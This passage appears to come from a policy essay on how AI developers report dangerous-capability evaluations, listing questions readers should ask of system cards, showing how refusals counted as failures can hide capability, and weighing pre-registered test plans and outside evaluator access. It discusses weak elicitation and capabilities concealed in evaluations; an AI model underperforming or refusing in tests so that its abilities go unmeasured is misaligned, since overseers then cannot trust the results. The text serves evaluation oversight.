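1. Which version of the model did the evaluators test, and which techniques did they use in each test? OpenAI did not specify this for several of its techniques with GPT-5.
2. Did they leave out anything basic? Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had not asked the model to reason in steps.
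3. How many attempts did the model get, and how many could an attacker make? Twelve attempts at a hacking exercise can easily miss an ability that appears once in 50.
4. Does the developer claim that its elicitation was thorough, or that the model is far from the threshold? Anthropic's 2024 statement blurred the two.
5. Have the threshold or the tasks changed since the last model? Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, so a reader comparing two of its models should check which version applied to each.
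6. How large is the margin, and what measurement supports it? Anthropic could not confidently predict the sixfold buffer in its earlier policy.
7. Who tested the model from outside, and for how long? The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, well short of the 20 business days in the Code.
8. How old is the newest test? For Claude Mythos 5.1, the newest automated test for the higher biology and chemistry threshold that an outside reviewer knew of was more than three months old at release.

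A system card that gives only the total score can omit a detail that would reverse a decision. Suppose the developer of the laptop model publishes a score of 9 out of 60 on problems like those in the university's exam. The upper 95% confidence limit is about 25%, or 30% with the five-point margin, so the university would allow laptops. But if six of the 51 failures were refusals, the cautious score, which counts refusals as successes, would be 15 out of 60. The upper limit would then be about 36%, or 41% with the margin, and the university would ban laptops.

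If a developer leaves these questions unanswered, the score may still be accurate, but readers have no grounds for treating it as more than a lower bound.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since published jailbreaks and test tasks can help attackers. The Code therefore lets signatories remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. Anthropic says it redacts details such as its training methods and the organisations it works with.

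These reasons apply to the contents of a prompt or a training set, but are much weaker for the number of staff hours or attempts, the stopping rule, or the date of the plan. An attacker might learn roughly how much effort had failed, but a developer could reduce that risk by publishing ranges. It could also say that it had fine-tuned a model for a dangerous task without explaining how.

Objections about effort and speed are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that a tight deadline can lead to worse elicitation, and reporting takes time that evaluators could spend improving a scaffold. However, evaluators need most of these records for their own work, and they can reuse much of a plan for the next model. Developers can also publish conclusions quickly when they want to. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra,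 a conclusion it had reached the night before. Explaining the methods takes longer, so a developer could do that in a later update.

Another reason is that nobody knows which tests will matter for future models. GovAI, commenting on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as a whole, argues that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That is a fair defence of a policy that doesn't name tests years ahead, but it isn't a reason why a company couldn't commit to an elicitation plan a few weeks before testing a particular model.

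Confidential registration would address much of the concern about misuse and trade secrets. Signatories to the Code already send the AI Office their Model Reports and must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for ten years. But the reports arrive after the tests, so the AI Office can't tell from them whether the test plan came before the results. If developers submitted the plan before testing, officials could compare it with the report and ask about any departures. Officials would need enough skilled staff, and the public would benefit only if they published the outcome. Even a short notice giving the date of the plan, the number of deviations and whether the main result followed the plan would help readers of the system card.

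Outside evaluators can test some claims directly. After release, signatories must give a suitable number of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. If an outside team clearly beats the published score on comparable tasks, it has shown that the developer's elicitation fell short. The developer normally cannot delay publication of such a finding by more than 30 business days, but people may be relying on a claim the developer knows is wrong for those six or so weeks.
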